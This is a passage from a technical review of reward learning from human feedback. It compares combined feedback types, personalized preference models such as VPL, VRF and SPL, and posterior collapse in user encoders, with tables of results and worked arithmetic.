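| `grid_trap` | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 90.0 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 105.6 | 93.5 |

Combining all four feedback types gave the best score, or tied for it, in four environments. The gain was clearest in `grid_trap`, where no single type scored above 78.3. Maps of the learned rewards suggest why the types complement each other there. Demonstrations gave confident estimates along the expert's route but few elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes gave high rewards to squares that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal, and stops marked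 the squares to avoid.

In LunarLander, however, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, and adding any other feedback lowered the score; adding comparisons, for example, reduced it to 75.6. Across all six environments, 19 of the 36 pairs of feedback types scored lower than the better of the two types alone, although many of the differences were small. Baur and colleagues note that adding stops to ratings raised the score in `grid_sparse` from 58.8 to 70.6, but stops alone scored 90.0 there.

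More information can mislead even an exact Bayesian learner in a particular case, but it should help on average if the model of the feedback is right. Losses in half of the pairs are therefore a reason to suspect the objective or its optimization. The equal weight given to each feedback type may be the cause, but with only ten runs, the losses could also be due to chance.

Joint training clearly beat the simplest alternative, which is to train a separate reward model on each feedback type and average their outputs. Averaging scored 94.1 in `grid_sparse`, 54.9 in `grid_cliff`, 47.3 in `grid_trap` and 59.9 in LunarLander. Separately trained rewards can differ in scale and in potential shaping, so averaging them mixes quantities that aren't comparable.

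### How close the learned rewards are to the true ones

A policy can score well with a poor reward function if the reward is right along the policy's route. Baur and colleagues therefore also report the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in the grids. EPIC removes potential shaping from both reward functions, then computes the correlation $r$ between them over a set of transitions. The distance, $\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$, is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, positive scaling or a constant, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones.

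| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `grid_cliff` | 0.614 | 0.651 | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.481 |
| `grid_sparse` | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.470 | 0.413 | 0.383 |
| `grid_trap` | 0.627 | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.719 | 0.520 |

Combining all four feedback types gave a smaller distance to the true reward than any single type in all three grids. Only comparisons with ratings did slightly better in `grid_sparse`, with a distance of 0.380. The distances with all four types are still large, corresponding to correlations with the true reward of roughly 0.54, 0.71 and 0.46. In `grid_trap`, the reward learned from one demonstration was essentially uncorrelated with the true reward, but the resulting policy still scored 46.5.

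Return and distance can also rank methods differently. In `grid_cliff`, comparisons with demonstrations had a better distance than demonstrations with stops (0.533 versus 0.626) but a lower return (80.1 versus 99.2).

An inaccurate reward matters more when the environment changes. Baur and colleagues froze the learned rewards and trained new policies in altered environments: two grids with more random movement, Acrobot with different arm lengths, and LunarLander with stronger gravity and wind. In the grids and Acrobot, policies trained on the combined reward generally lost less performance than policies trained on a reward from a single feedback type, and less than a behavioural clone. In LunarLander, demonstrations alone again did well.

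### The same amount of feedback for every combination

In the main experiment, a combination of feedback types has more data than any of those types alone. All four types together supply 385 items in each grid, while the demonstration-only model has one. Baur and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which every combination had the same total number of items, and they used a search to choose how to divide them among the types.

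In the control tasks, combinations matched or beat the best single type. In the grids, using the whole budget for one informative type often beat dividing it, and the best combinations were pairs, so some of the advantage of combining types there came from the amount of feedback. The same number of items can also take different amounts of work, since a demonstration contains a whole sequence of choices and a rating is one click.

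An earlier version of the paper reports scores for 36 budgets in each grid, and in those results more feedback did not always help. With demonstrations only, adding a second demonstration lowered the score from 62.6 to 32.0 in `grid_cliff`, from 65.0 to 45.5 in `grid_sparse` and from 15.6 to 12.6 in `grid_trap`. But with stops only, going from 128 to 256 stops in `grid_trap` raised the score from −15.2 to 56.1.

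### Corrupted feedback

Baur and colleagues also tested the model when its assumptions about the people giving feedback were wrong. They made the simulated judges and demonstrators less reliable than the model assumed, added noise to the returns behind the ratings, or changed how readily the supervisor stopped the agent. Each cell shows the score before and after the corruption.

| Corrupted type | `grid_cliff`, that type alone | `grid_cliff`, all four | `grid_sparse`, that type alone | `grid_sparse`, all four |
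| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 | 95 → 10 | 100 → 50 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| All four | | 100 → 43 | | 100 → 50 |

With all four types of feedback, the model kept at least 90% of its normal performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. Corrupted demonstrations reduced it to between 38% and 50%, about as much as corrupting all four types. Performance varied widely between runs. In `grid_sparse`, the reported mean was 50 with a standard error of 16.7, which is what five perfect runs and five complete failures would produce.

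The bad demonstration probably did more harm than leaving it out would have. In `grid_cliff`, comparisons and ratings alone scored 91.9. Adding stops and one bad demonstration lowered the score to 38, although the other 384 items were sound.

One possible explanation is the averaged objective, which gives that one demonstration as much weight as 256 stops. Another is that the model assumes an almost perfect demonstrator, so even an exact posterior would shift a long way to explain a few bad actions. Repeating the test with summed log-likelihoods would help distinguish the two explanations.

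### Feedback from programs that know the reward

Baur and colleagues name as a limitation that all the feedback in these experiments was simulated from the true reward. Apart from the corruption test, the simulated comparisons, demonstrations and stops follow the same kinds of formula that the model assumes. The experiments therefore test whether MAVRL can recover a reward when its assumptions about human behaviour are broadly right.

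The simulated judge also makes many mistakes. It compares the average reward per step with $\beta = 5$, so for two ten-step segments whose total rewards differ by 1, it picks the better one only 62% of the time. This may partly explain why comparisons alone did so poorly in several environments.

The simulated ratings, by contrast, contain no errors in the standard set-up. The program sorts the segments by return and gives each fifth its own rating. The ordered logit assumes random errors, and when there are none, its likelihood keeps increasing as the differences between returns grow. The prior, not the ratings, then limits the scale of the learned reward.

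All four likelihoods also refer to a single reward function shared by everyone who gives feedback, so the posterior cannot represent disagreement between judges.

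## A posterior over the tastes of each user

When users want opposite things, a posterior over one shared reward can concentrate on a reward that no user has. Suppose that 60% of users prefer a detailed answer to a concise one by two units of reward, and the other 40% prefer the concise answer by the same amount. With $\beta = 1$, each user picks the answer they prefer 88% of the time, so the detailed answer wins $0.6 \times 0.88 + 0.4 \times 0.12 = 0.576$ of all comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fits this share best with a reward difference of $\ln(0.576/0.424) = 0.31$.

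| | Reward difference | Chance of choosing the detailed answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 2 | 88% |
| Minority | −2 | 12% |
| Single reward model | 0.31 | 58% |

More comparisons only narrow the posterior around 0.31. A system that maximizes this reward gives everyone the detailed answer, which minority users would pick 12% of the time. If the groups were equally large, the difference would be zero, and the model could not distinguish a pair of answers that divides users from a pair between which users have no preference.

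A weak preference of the majority can also outweigh a strong one of the minority. If 85% of users prefer A by 0.5 and 15% prefer B by 5, A wins 53% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, although B is better on average by 0.33. The minority's preference is ten times stronger, but a person can do no more in a comparison than choose B every time. (The average assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone, which choices alone cannot establish.)

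### An earlier version for demonstrations

Demonstrations have the same problem. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, trained on demonstrations in which a simulated four-legged "ant" walked either forwards or backwards, with no labels for the direction. A standard method that learns one reward from all the demonstrations reached an average return of 128, compared with 969 for the expert.

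Yu and colleagues' own method, PEMIRL, adds a context variable $m$ that represents the task. An inference network reads a single demonstration and outputs a distribution over $m$, and the reward function takes $m$ as an extra input. PEMIRL's return was 846. The learned reward was also useful after they disabled two of the ant's legs, forcing it to find a new way to walk. A policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored 153, compared with 331 for an expert and −76 for a policy trained on the single reward.

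The basic set-up allows the reward function to ignore $m$, so PEMIRL adds a training term that is high when the inference network can recover $m$ from behaviour that the reward for $m$ produces.

### Variational preference learning

VPL, by Poddar and colleagues, applies the same idea to comparisons. The latent vector $z$ now stands for a person's tastes, and the Bradley–Terry model uses rewards that depend on it:

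$$p_\phi(s_A \succ s_B \mid z) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(s_A, z) - r_\phi(s_B, z)\big).$$

In the first example, $z$ could be a single number that is positive for users who like detail and negative for the rest. The decoder $r_\phi$ would then give the detailed answer a high reward when $z$ is positive and a low one when it is negative.

Training uses each person's choices in two roles. The encoder reads a set of them, the context $C$, and outputs a Gaussian $q_\psi(z \mid C)$. The decoder then has to predict a further choice $y$ by the same person between two new options. For one such prediction, Poddar and colleagues maximize

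$$\mathbb E_{q_\psi(z \mid C)}\big[\log p_\phi(y \mid s_A, s_B, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

averaged over people, contexts and predicted choices. If the decoder had to predict the same choices that the encoder reads, as in a variational autoencoder, the encoder could simply pass on the answers, without learning anything about tastes that carries over to new questions.

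In the language-model version, a frozen copy of the model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding beforehand. The decoder is a small network that takes the embedding of a new answer and a draw of $z$. For larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues found that they also had to repeat every predicted choice four or eight times, each time with a different context from the same person, so that the encoder would learn to give similar results for different samples of one person's choices.

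### How much the choices should narrow the Gaussian

The objective is a valid lower bound on the log-probability of the predicted choice. But like the objective in *VRM*, it counts the KL term too often, once for every predicted choice instead of once per person.

If $z$ is the reward difference between two answers, the best Gaussian is therefore the same after a thousand identical choices as after one. A decoder trained with the encoder can compensate by making rewards more sensitive to $z$, but the penalty for each prediction stays the same.

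A KL weight of $1/n$ would correct this for a person with $n$ predicted choices, so small weights are easier to justify here than in most models. In the robotics experiments, the weight repeatedly rises from 0 to 1 and resets during training. In the language experiments, it is 0.0001 for one dataset and 0 for the other, UltraFeedback-P.

At zero, the prior has no influence. Noise in $z$ can only make the predictions worse, so the best Gaussian shrinks towards a point, or the decoder spreads users so far apart that the noise no longer matters. So the results on UltraFeedback-P are evidence that an encoder can recognize a user from a few choices, but they do not test variational inference. The reimplementation of VPL in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) also omits the variance, setting it to zero at evaluation.

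### Rewards on different scales

Once the reward model is trained, VPL can train a single policy for all users, with $z$ as an input. It draws a $z$ from the prior for each recorded trajectory, computes the rewards for that $z$, and trains the policy on the result. To serve a particular person, VPL infers $z$ from a few of their choices.

Poddar and colleagues found that the rewards for different values of $z$ had very different scales. If a person's choices never contradict each other, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward differences grow, so the scale depends on the details of training and can differ from person to person. A policy trained on everyone's rewards at once then learns mostly from the people whose rewards have the largest scale.

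Their fix replaces the reward of a state with its average chance of winning a comparison:

$$\tilde r(s, z) = \mathbb E_{s'}\big[\,p_\phi(s \succ s' \mid z)\,\big],$$

where $s'$ is drawn from a fixed set of states, 1,000 in the experiments. For example, suppose that two people rank three states in the same order, with learned rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the first person and 0, 10 and 20 for the second. With these three states as the comparison set, the new rewards are:

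| | Worst state | Middle state | Best state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Second person | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The second person's range was ten times the first person's and is now 1.6 times as large. But large differences in reward also disappear. If the second person's best state had a reward of 1,000 instead of 20, its new reward would still be 0.83. Because a policy maximizes the sum of rewards over time, compressing the rewards this way can change which behaviour is best.

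In a maze, this version reached the right goal more often than VPL with raw rewards or with two other kinds of scaling. Dividing by the average reward for each $z$ did worst. On a robot-arm task, dividing by the largest reward worked about as well as using win probabilities.

### Robots that serve several users

The robotics experiments of 2024 use simulated people with known tastes. Poddar and colleagues trained the reward model on their comparisons, trained a policy on recorded data, and measured how often it did what the current user wanted. There were four tasks:

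- A point moves through a maze to one of two goals, or one of ten in a harder version. Users prefer states closer to their own goal.
- A robot arm puts a box in one of two places on a table.
- A mobile robot puts a bowl in one of five places in a house. Each user has a ranking of the five.
- A robot tidies a kitchen, sorting objects by material for some users and by function for others.

The single Bradley–Terry reward failed as the arithmetic predicts. In the maze, its policy went to a wrong goal, and in the house, where most of the simulated users ranked the desk first, it applied that preference to everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gave a high variance where users disagreed but couldn't identify which user had which preference. VPL had a higher success rate than both on all four tasks. In the maze with two goals, it came close to a policy given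 the user's goal, and it still outperformed both methods with 100 users in the bowl task.

In the tidying task, some questions reveal nothing about a user's tastes, because everyone would answer them the same way. VPL became more accurate as its context included more answers.

### Two language datasets built around disagreement

Poddar and colleagues built their own datasets for language models because no large dataset contained many choices from each of many people. For one of them, Pets, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Two simulated groups both like birds best and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other prefers cats to dogs. The "divergent" version contains only the comparisons of cats with dogs.

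UltraFeedback-P starts from a public dataset in which each answer has separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Each simulated user cares about one of the four. The two-user version has a helpfulness user and an honesty user, and leaves out every pair of answers on which they agree or are indifferent. The four-user version leaves out only the pairs on which all four users agree and those in which the given user scores both answers equally. The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicts correctly.

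| Dataset and base model | Bradley–Terry | Distributional preference learning | VPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets, divergent, GPT-2 | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Pets, full, GPT-2 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users, GPT-2 | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback-P, two users, Llama 2 7B | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
| UltraFeedback-P, four users, GPT-2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

The gain of 25 points or more with two users is real, but it is measured against a baseline that ignores the user. The two users give opposite answers to every remaining pair, so any such model is right about half the time.

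A control experiment with only the honesty user gives a better baseline, with VPL scoring 77.2% and the Bradley–Terry model 77.0%. VPL's 75% with two users is close to that, so it probably identified the user almost every time, and most of its errors were probably ones a reward model makes even with a single user. With four users, the encoder receives between two and eight choices, some of which don't help tell the users apart. If the other three tastes are about as easy to predict as honesty, VPL achieved only about a third of the gain that perfect identification would have given.

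Recognition was also easier than it would be in practice. The encoder's contexts always came from the same 100 comparisons (16 for Llama 2), so it could learn what each answer to these questions revealed. Poddar and colleagues name this fixed set as a limitation and compare it to a survey that a new user fills in. VPL still beat the other models when 25% of the survey answers were flipped at test time, but it fell to the level of the Bradley–Terry model at 50%, where the answers contain no information.

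### One Gaussian for every choice

Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, introduced, also reads a person's choices and outputs a Gaussian. VPL combines the choices with self-attention and outputs one Gaussian at the end. VRF outputs a Gaussian for each choice separately, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and multiplies them together. In each dimension, the product is another Gaussian with

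$$\frac{1}{\sigma_u^2} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu_u = \sigma_u^2 \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

The precision is $1/\sigma_i^2$. Suppose one choice vaguely suggests a taste for detail, with mean 2 and variance 1, and another more clearly suggests a neutral taste, with mean 0 and variance 0.25. Their precisions are 1 and 4. The combined precision is 5, so the variance is 0.2. The combined mean is $(1 \times 2 + 4 \times 0)/5 = 0.4$, compared with 1 for an unweighted average of the two means.

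Under this rule, the order of the choices doesn't affect the posterior, and each choice adds to its precision. However, if a judge who chose A over B does so again, the second Gaussian is the same as the first, so the variance halves but the mean stays where it was, whereas the mean of an exact posterior would move further towards A.

Contradictory choices don't widen the combined posterior either. In the two-choice example, the combined variance would be 0.2 even if the means were 2 and −50. Lee and colleagues describe two users with ten choices each, and attribute the difference in their $\sigma_u$ to the first user's greater variety. The first user has varied tastes and a $\sigma_u$ of 0.56, while the second has two clear tastes and a $\sigma_u$ of 0.36. But the formula doesn't include the spread of the means, so the difference must come from the individual $\sigma_i$, which the encoder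 computes from one choice at a time.

### Shared bases and the weights of a user

VPL's decoder can be any function of the answer and $z$. VRF restricts it to a weighted sum of $K$ basis rewards that all users share:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x, y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, and the weights are positive and sum to one. Each basis reward scores a different style. When Lee and colleagues asked a language model to describe the eight styles learned from one dataset, its labels included "Direct & Structured" and "Empathetic & Principled". The choices of many people train each basis, so the model only has to work out a new user's mixture.

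Each basis also has its own Gaussian $p_k$ in the same space as the users, and users get more weight on the bases they are close to. VRF measures closeness with the squared Wasserstein distance, which for Gaussians with independent components has a simple form:

$$W^2(q_u, p_k) = \frac1D\Big(\lVert \mu_u - \mu_k\rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma_u - \sigma_k\rVert^2\Big), \qquad w_{u,k} \propto e^{-W^2(q_u, p_k)/\tau}.$$

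Here $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\tau$ is a temperature. The user from the two-choice example has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.45. With $D = 1$, $\tau = 1$, and two bases that have means 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 each, the squared distances are 0.16 and 2.56, and the weights are 0.92 and 0.08.

This matching accounts for uncertainty about the user only in a limited sense, although Lee and colleagues present it as a way to do so. In the example, a user with the same mean and a hundred times the variance would get the same weights, because the standard deviation term is the same for both bases and cancels. When the bases have different widths, an uncertain user's weights shift towards the wide ones. Averaging the weights over draws of the user's position would behave more as one expects, bringing a very uncertain user's weights closer together.

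### A loss that shrinks when the bases disagree

For a pair of answers, let $\Delta_k$ be the difference in the $k$-th basis reward. VRF treats the user's reward difference as a Gaussian whose mean and variance are the weighted mean and variance of the $\Delta_k$:

$$\mu_\Delta = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \sigma_\Delta^2 = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,(\Delta_k - \mu_\Delta)^2.$$

The Bradley–Terry probability, averaged over this Gaussian, is approximately

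$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1 + \pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right),$$

and the loss is its negative logarithm. If two bases have equal weights and differences of 4 and −2, the mean is 1 and the variance is 9. The model predicts the preferred answer with probability 0.62, where the plain formula gives 0.73, and the gradient with respect to the mean is a third smaller. If all the weight is on one basis, the variance is zero and the loss is the ordinary one.

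The variance $\sigma_\Delta^2$ measures how much the bases disagree about a pair, and the user's $\sigma_u$ affects it only through the weights. The correction never changes which answer the model ranks higher, so it can raise accuracy only by changing what the model learns.

The objective has two more terms. The first pushes the basis Gaussians apart so that they don't all learn the same style. The second is the KL divergence from the user's Gaussian to the prior, weighted by 0.001. VRF's prior is the average of the $K$ basis Gaussians, $p(z) = \frac1K\sum_k p_k(z)$, so the KL term pulls users towards known styles instead of a single centre. This divergence has no closed form, so the program estimates it from five draws of $z$. The total would not be an ELBO even if the weight were 1, because the loss does not average the log-likelihood over draws from the user's Gaussian.

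### VRF's accuracy and ablations

Lee and colleagues use three datasets, each with as many new users at test time as users in training.

- PersonalLLM has 1,000 simulated users in each group. Each one mixes the scores of ten existing reward models in their own proportions, and compares the best and the worst of eight answers.
- TL;DR has 20 human annotators in each group, who compared summaries of Reddit posts.
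- PRISM has 623 people in each group, who rated answers in their own conversations with language models.

The table gives accuracy for old and new users, averaged over five runs, with the small language model Qwen3-0.6B as the backbone. PAL, a competing method, places each user at a point in a shared space and rewards answers near that point.

| Dataset | Bradley–Terry | VPL | PAL | VRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
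| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 90.4 | 86.6 | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 94.7 | 91.6 | 92.9 | 96.6 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per user | 60.9 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| PRISM | 60.1 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.8 |

VRF was the most accurate on every dataset, and its lead over the Bradley–Terry model was larger when users were more diverse. On the two datasets with real people, the lead was two percentage points or less. Increasing the backbone from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on PRISM only from 60.9% to 61.6%. VRF can compute a new user's weights in one pass through the encoder, whereas PAL and two other methods have to run an optimization.

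In another test on PRISM, each reward model chose the best of eight answers to a new user's question, and GPT-5.1 judged the choices using the user's profile. VRF again did best, but the eight answers were written in the styles of VRF's own bases, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

The ablations remove or replace one part at a time:

| Version | PersonalLLM, very diverse | TL;DR | PRISM |
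| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 92.6 | 61.1 | 58.2 |
| No term to separate the bases | 91.7 | 61.2 | 58.2 |
| No KL term | 93.3 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| Standard normal prior | 91.7 | 61.1 | 60.2 |
| Average instead of product of Gaussians | 94.9 | 62.2 | 61.1 |

The product of Gaussians is the part of VRF that uses the encoder's variances most directly, but replacing it lowers the score by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. The variance-attenuated loss and the separation of the bases matter much more, since removing either one puts VRF below the Bradley–Terry model on PRISM. The prior also matters. On two of the three datasets, a standard normal prior does worse than no KL term. Most of VRF's advantage therefore seems to come from well-separated shared bases and a loss that suits them, and less from its estimates of uncertainty about each user.

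### Why VPL beat the non-personalized model in 2024 and lost to it in 2026

On all three datasets in the comparison by Lee and colleagues, VPL scores below the model that ignores users. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also test both models. The *PerSPL* figures below are for new users.

| Study | Data | Bradley–Terry | VPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | PersonalLLM, similar users | 89.0 | 89.8 |
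| | HelpSteer2 | 63.2 | 59.6 |
| | TL;DR, 100 comparisons per user | 64.3 | 56.9 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 78.1 | 61.9 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Art and entertainment | 59.3 | 58.3 |
| | Lifestyle and personal development | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| | Society and culture | 60.9 | 67.0 |

The large deficits in the first study are weak evidence about VPL's design, because Xu and colleagues ran VPL on GPT-2, as in its published code, while the Bradley–Terry model used features from a much stronger model. In the second study, both models were fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and VPL was clearly ahead in two of three areas.

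The results are mixed partly because the datasets differ in how much people disagree. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement in *When Personalization Meets Reality*. Among the five busiest annotators of TL;DR, at least one dissented on 49% of pairs, and the majority's choice matched each annotator's 81% to 87% of the time. In a version of PersonalLLM with eight users, at least one user dissented on 87% of pairs, but 30% or more of the users dissented on only 16% of pairs. In the two-user version of UltraFeedback-P, the users disagree on every pair.

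Going by these figures, a perfect model of the majority would probably get more than 80% of the choices on TL;DR right, but all the models that Lee and colleagues tested got less than 65%. On this dataset, the models have more to gain from learning what makes a good summary than from learning how users' tastes differ.

A lack of disagreement can explain why VPL gains nothing, but not why it loses three or four points. If VPL ignored $z$, it would be a Bradley–Terry model, and it did match the Bradley–Terry model in the control experiment with one honesty user. Lee and colleagues point to posterior collapse, which Kim and Kim (2026) found in VPL in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But collapse, too, would lower VPL only to the level of a single reward. To fall below that level, VPL must learn something harmful from $z$ or train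 less well for some other reason.

VPL's deficit is just as large on PersonalLLM, which has 1,000 people in training, as on TL;DR, which has only 20. So the deficit probably isn't due to a shortage of people alone, even though each person gives the encoder only one example of how tastes show up in choices.

Tuning is another possible explanation. Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the number of bases and several other settings for VRF, but tuned the rival methods by their original protocols. VPL's protocol was designed for older models and a fixed survey. The ranking of baselines can also differ between studies. On PersonalLLM's similar users, LoRe, which gives each user a fixed set of weights on shared bases, scored two points below the Bradley–Terry model in Lee and colleagues' comparison and five points above it in Xu and colleagues' comparison.

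VPL may also make poor use of longer histories. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that it did well with 10 responses from a user but no better with 20. Training VPL on the same data with $z$ fixed at zero would help to find the cause of its lower accuracy. If its accuracy rose to that of the Bradley–Terry model, the cause would be the encoder. If it stayed low, the cause would be the rest of the network or its training.

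## When the encoder's output is ignored: posterior collapse

A user encoder is useful only if its output differs between users and the decoder responds to the difference. In posterior collapse, the encoder gives every user the same Gaussian, usually the prior, and the decoder ignores the latent vector $z$ when predicting choices.

Posterior collapse is well known in variational autoencoders with flexible decoders, such as recurrent networks that generate text. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) separates it into two conditions that can begin at different times. In inference collapse, the encoder outputs the prior for every input. In model collapse, the exact posterior equals the prior, because the decoder's predictions don't depend on $z$.

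### Likelihood gained against KL paid

Suppose again that two groups of users prefer opposite answers by two units of reward, so each user picks their preferred answer 88% of the time, but the groups are now equally large. A decoder that ignores $z$ can do no better than predict 50% for each answer, which gives an average log-likelihood of $\ln\frac12 = -0.693$ per choice.

An informative encoder could output $\mathcal N(1, 0.16)$ for one group and $\mathcal N(-1, 0.16)$ for the other. The decoder can then infer the group from the sign of $z$, which is wrong for only 0.6% of draws. The average log-likelihood rises to −0.375, a gain of 0.318. But the KL divergence from either Gaussian to the standard normal prior is

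$$\tfrac12\big(1 + 0.16 - 1 - \ln 0.16\big) = 0.996.$$

If the objective counts the KL term once for every predicted choice, the informative encoder scores 0.68 worse than the collapsed one. If the objective counts it once per person, the gains from predicting that person's choices add up while the KL term stays the same. The table shows how many predicted choices the same encoder then needs to make up for the KL term.

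| How the groups differ | Gain per predicted choice | Choices needed to exceed the KL cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2 units on every pair | 0.318 | 4 |
| By 2 units on one pair in five, with no disagreement on the rest | 0.064 | 16 |
| By 0.5 units on every pair | 0.030 | 34 |

A better encoder would not prevent collapse when VPL predicts a single choice. With a KL weight of 1, VPL's objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of one choice by an unknown user. A single reward function that reproduces the average share of choices for every pair already maximizes the average of that log-probability. An encoder can therefore beat the collapsed solution only if no single reward function can reproduce those shares. Otherwise, VPL can only work with a KL weight below 1. Poddar and colleagues used much smaller weights for language models.

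### Short records and strong decoders

Preference records are often short, so each person's data adds little to the likelihood term. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* reports collapse in a version of VPL that trains on separate devices without pooling their data. That version's objective counts the KL term once per device, and the paper attributes the collapse to each device having too few comparisons to outweigh that term.

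Short records are also poor evidence about the user. In the example, when the same person chooses twice between the same answers, the choices contradict each other 21% of the time. If the groups differ by only 0.5 units, this rises to 47%. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy feedback and the difficulty of compressing varied texts into one vector make $z$ unstable early in training, so that the decoder learns to ignore it.

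They also blame the strength of the decoder, which receives the whole prompt and answer and can predict many choices from these alone. This is true of pairs on which users agree, but where users disagree, even the strongest decoder needs $z$ to predict both groups' choices. Using $z$ can therefore still improve a strong decoder's predictions, but such a decoder can fit the shared preferences quickly, after which the encoder gets only a small and noisy gradient.

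The federated version had this problem with the language model Qwen-2 0.5B, which already favoured one answer in many pairs before training. The remedy was to drop the language model's scores at random on half of the training steps, leaving only $z$ to predict the choice.

### The swap test and active units

Kim and Kim (ICLR 2026) test for collapse in VPL by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in all of a user's comparisons and giving the result to the encoder. This creates a fictitious user with the opposite choices. If the encoder outputs the same mean and variance for both users, it isn't using the choices.

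On the Pets dataset, a VPL model based on Llama 3.1 8B failed this test because the difference between its two outputs fell to zero during training. With Llama 3.2 3B, the means moved apart until one was roughly the negative of the other, while the variances stayed almost the same.

A second test compares the log-probability the decoder assigns to the user's choice when $z$ comes from the encoder with the log-probability it assigns when $z$ is drawn from the prior. In collapsed VPL runs, the difference was negligible throughout training. The encoder's output varied at first, then drifted to a mean near 0 and a variance near 1.

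Kim and Kim count how many of the 1,024 components of $z$ are active units, meaning that the variance of their posterior mean across users exceeds 0.005. They ran VPL with three KL weights on their versions of UltraFeedback-P, in which each simulated user follows one of two or four scoring criteria. The table shows the percentage of active units, averaged over three runs.

| KL weight | Two types, Llama 3B | Two types, Llama 8B | Four types, either model |
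| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 88 | 91 | 0 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 14 | 91 | 0 |

With four types, VPL had no active units at any tested weight and predicted about 57% of choices correctly, the same as a single Bradley–Terry reward. Only the four-type data support Kim and Kim's statement, in their conference slides, that VPL collapses at every tested weight.

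The number of active units measures variation, and a component can vary without carrying useful information. With two types and a weight of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, about 90% of VPL's units were active, yet its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the single reward's. The count can also miss useful components. If a component's mean is 0.05 for half the users and −0.05 for the rest, its variance is 0.0025 and it counts as inactive. With a posterior standard deviation of 0.005, that component would still separate the two groups almost perfectly.

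### Three changes to VPL

Kim and Kim's remedy, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), builds the pattern from the successful Pets run into training. It changes the encoder's loss, the shape of the posterior and how the decoder uses $z$.

**Mirrored means.** In each training step, the encoder processes the user's comparisons and the reversed comparisons. An extra loss favours opposite means and equal log-variances $\ell$:

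$$\mathcal L_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac12\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big).$$

The first term is 0 when the two means point in opposite directions and 1 when they point the same way, so an encoder with the same non-zero mean for everyone gets the maximum penalty. The cosine ignores length, so the means may be tiny. The means also don't have to describe tastes, because any linear function of the chosen answer's embedding minus the rejected one's, without a constant term, changes sign when the choices are reversed.

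**A split flow.** An inverse autoregressive flow turns a draw from a Gaussian into a draw from a more flexible distribution, through a series of invertible steps. In each step, the shift and scale of every component depend on the components before it. SPL uses two steps. The encoder also outputs a context vector $c$ for the real user and $c_{\text{swap}}$ for the reversed one, and SPL splits them into

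$$c_d = \tfrac12(c - c_{\text{swap}}), \qquad c_s = \tfrac12(c + c_{\text{swap}}).$$

If a component of $c$ is 3 for the user and −1 for the reversed user, then $c_d = 2$ and $c_s = 1$. For the reversed user, $c_d$ becomes −2 and $c_s$ stays at 1. The flow uses $c_d$ only for the shift and $c_s$ only for the scale:

$$z_k = \mu_k(z_{k-1}, c_d) + \sigma_k(z_{k-1}, c_s) \odot z_{k-1},$$

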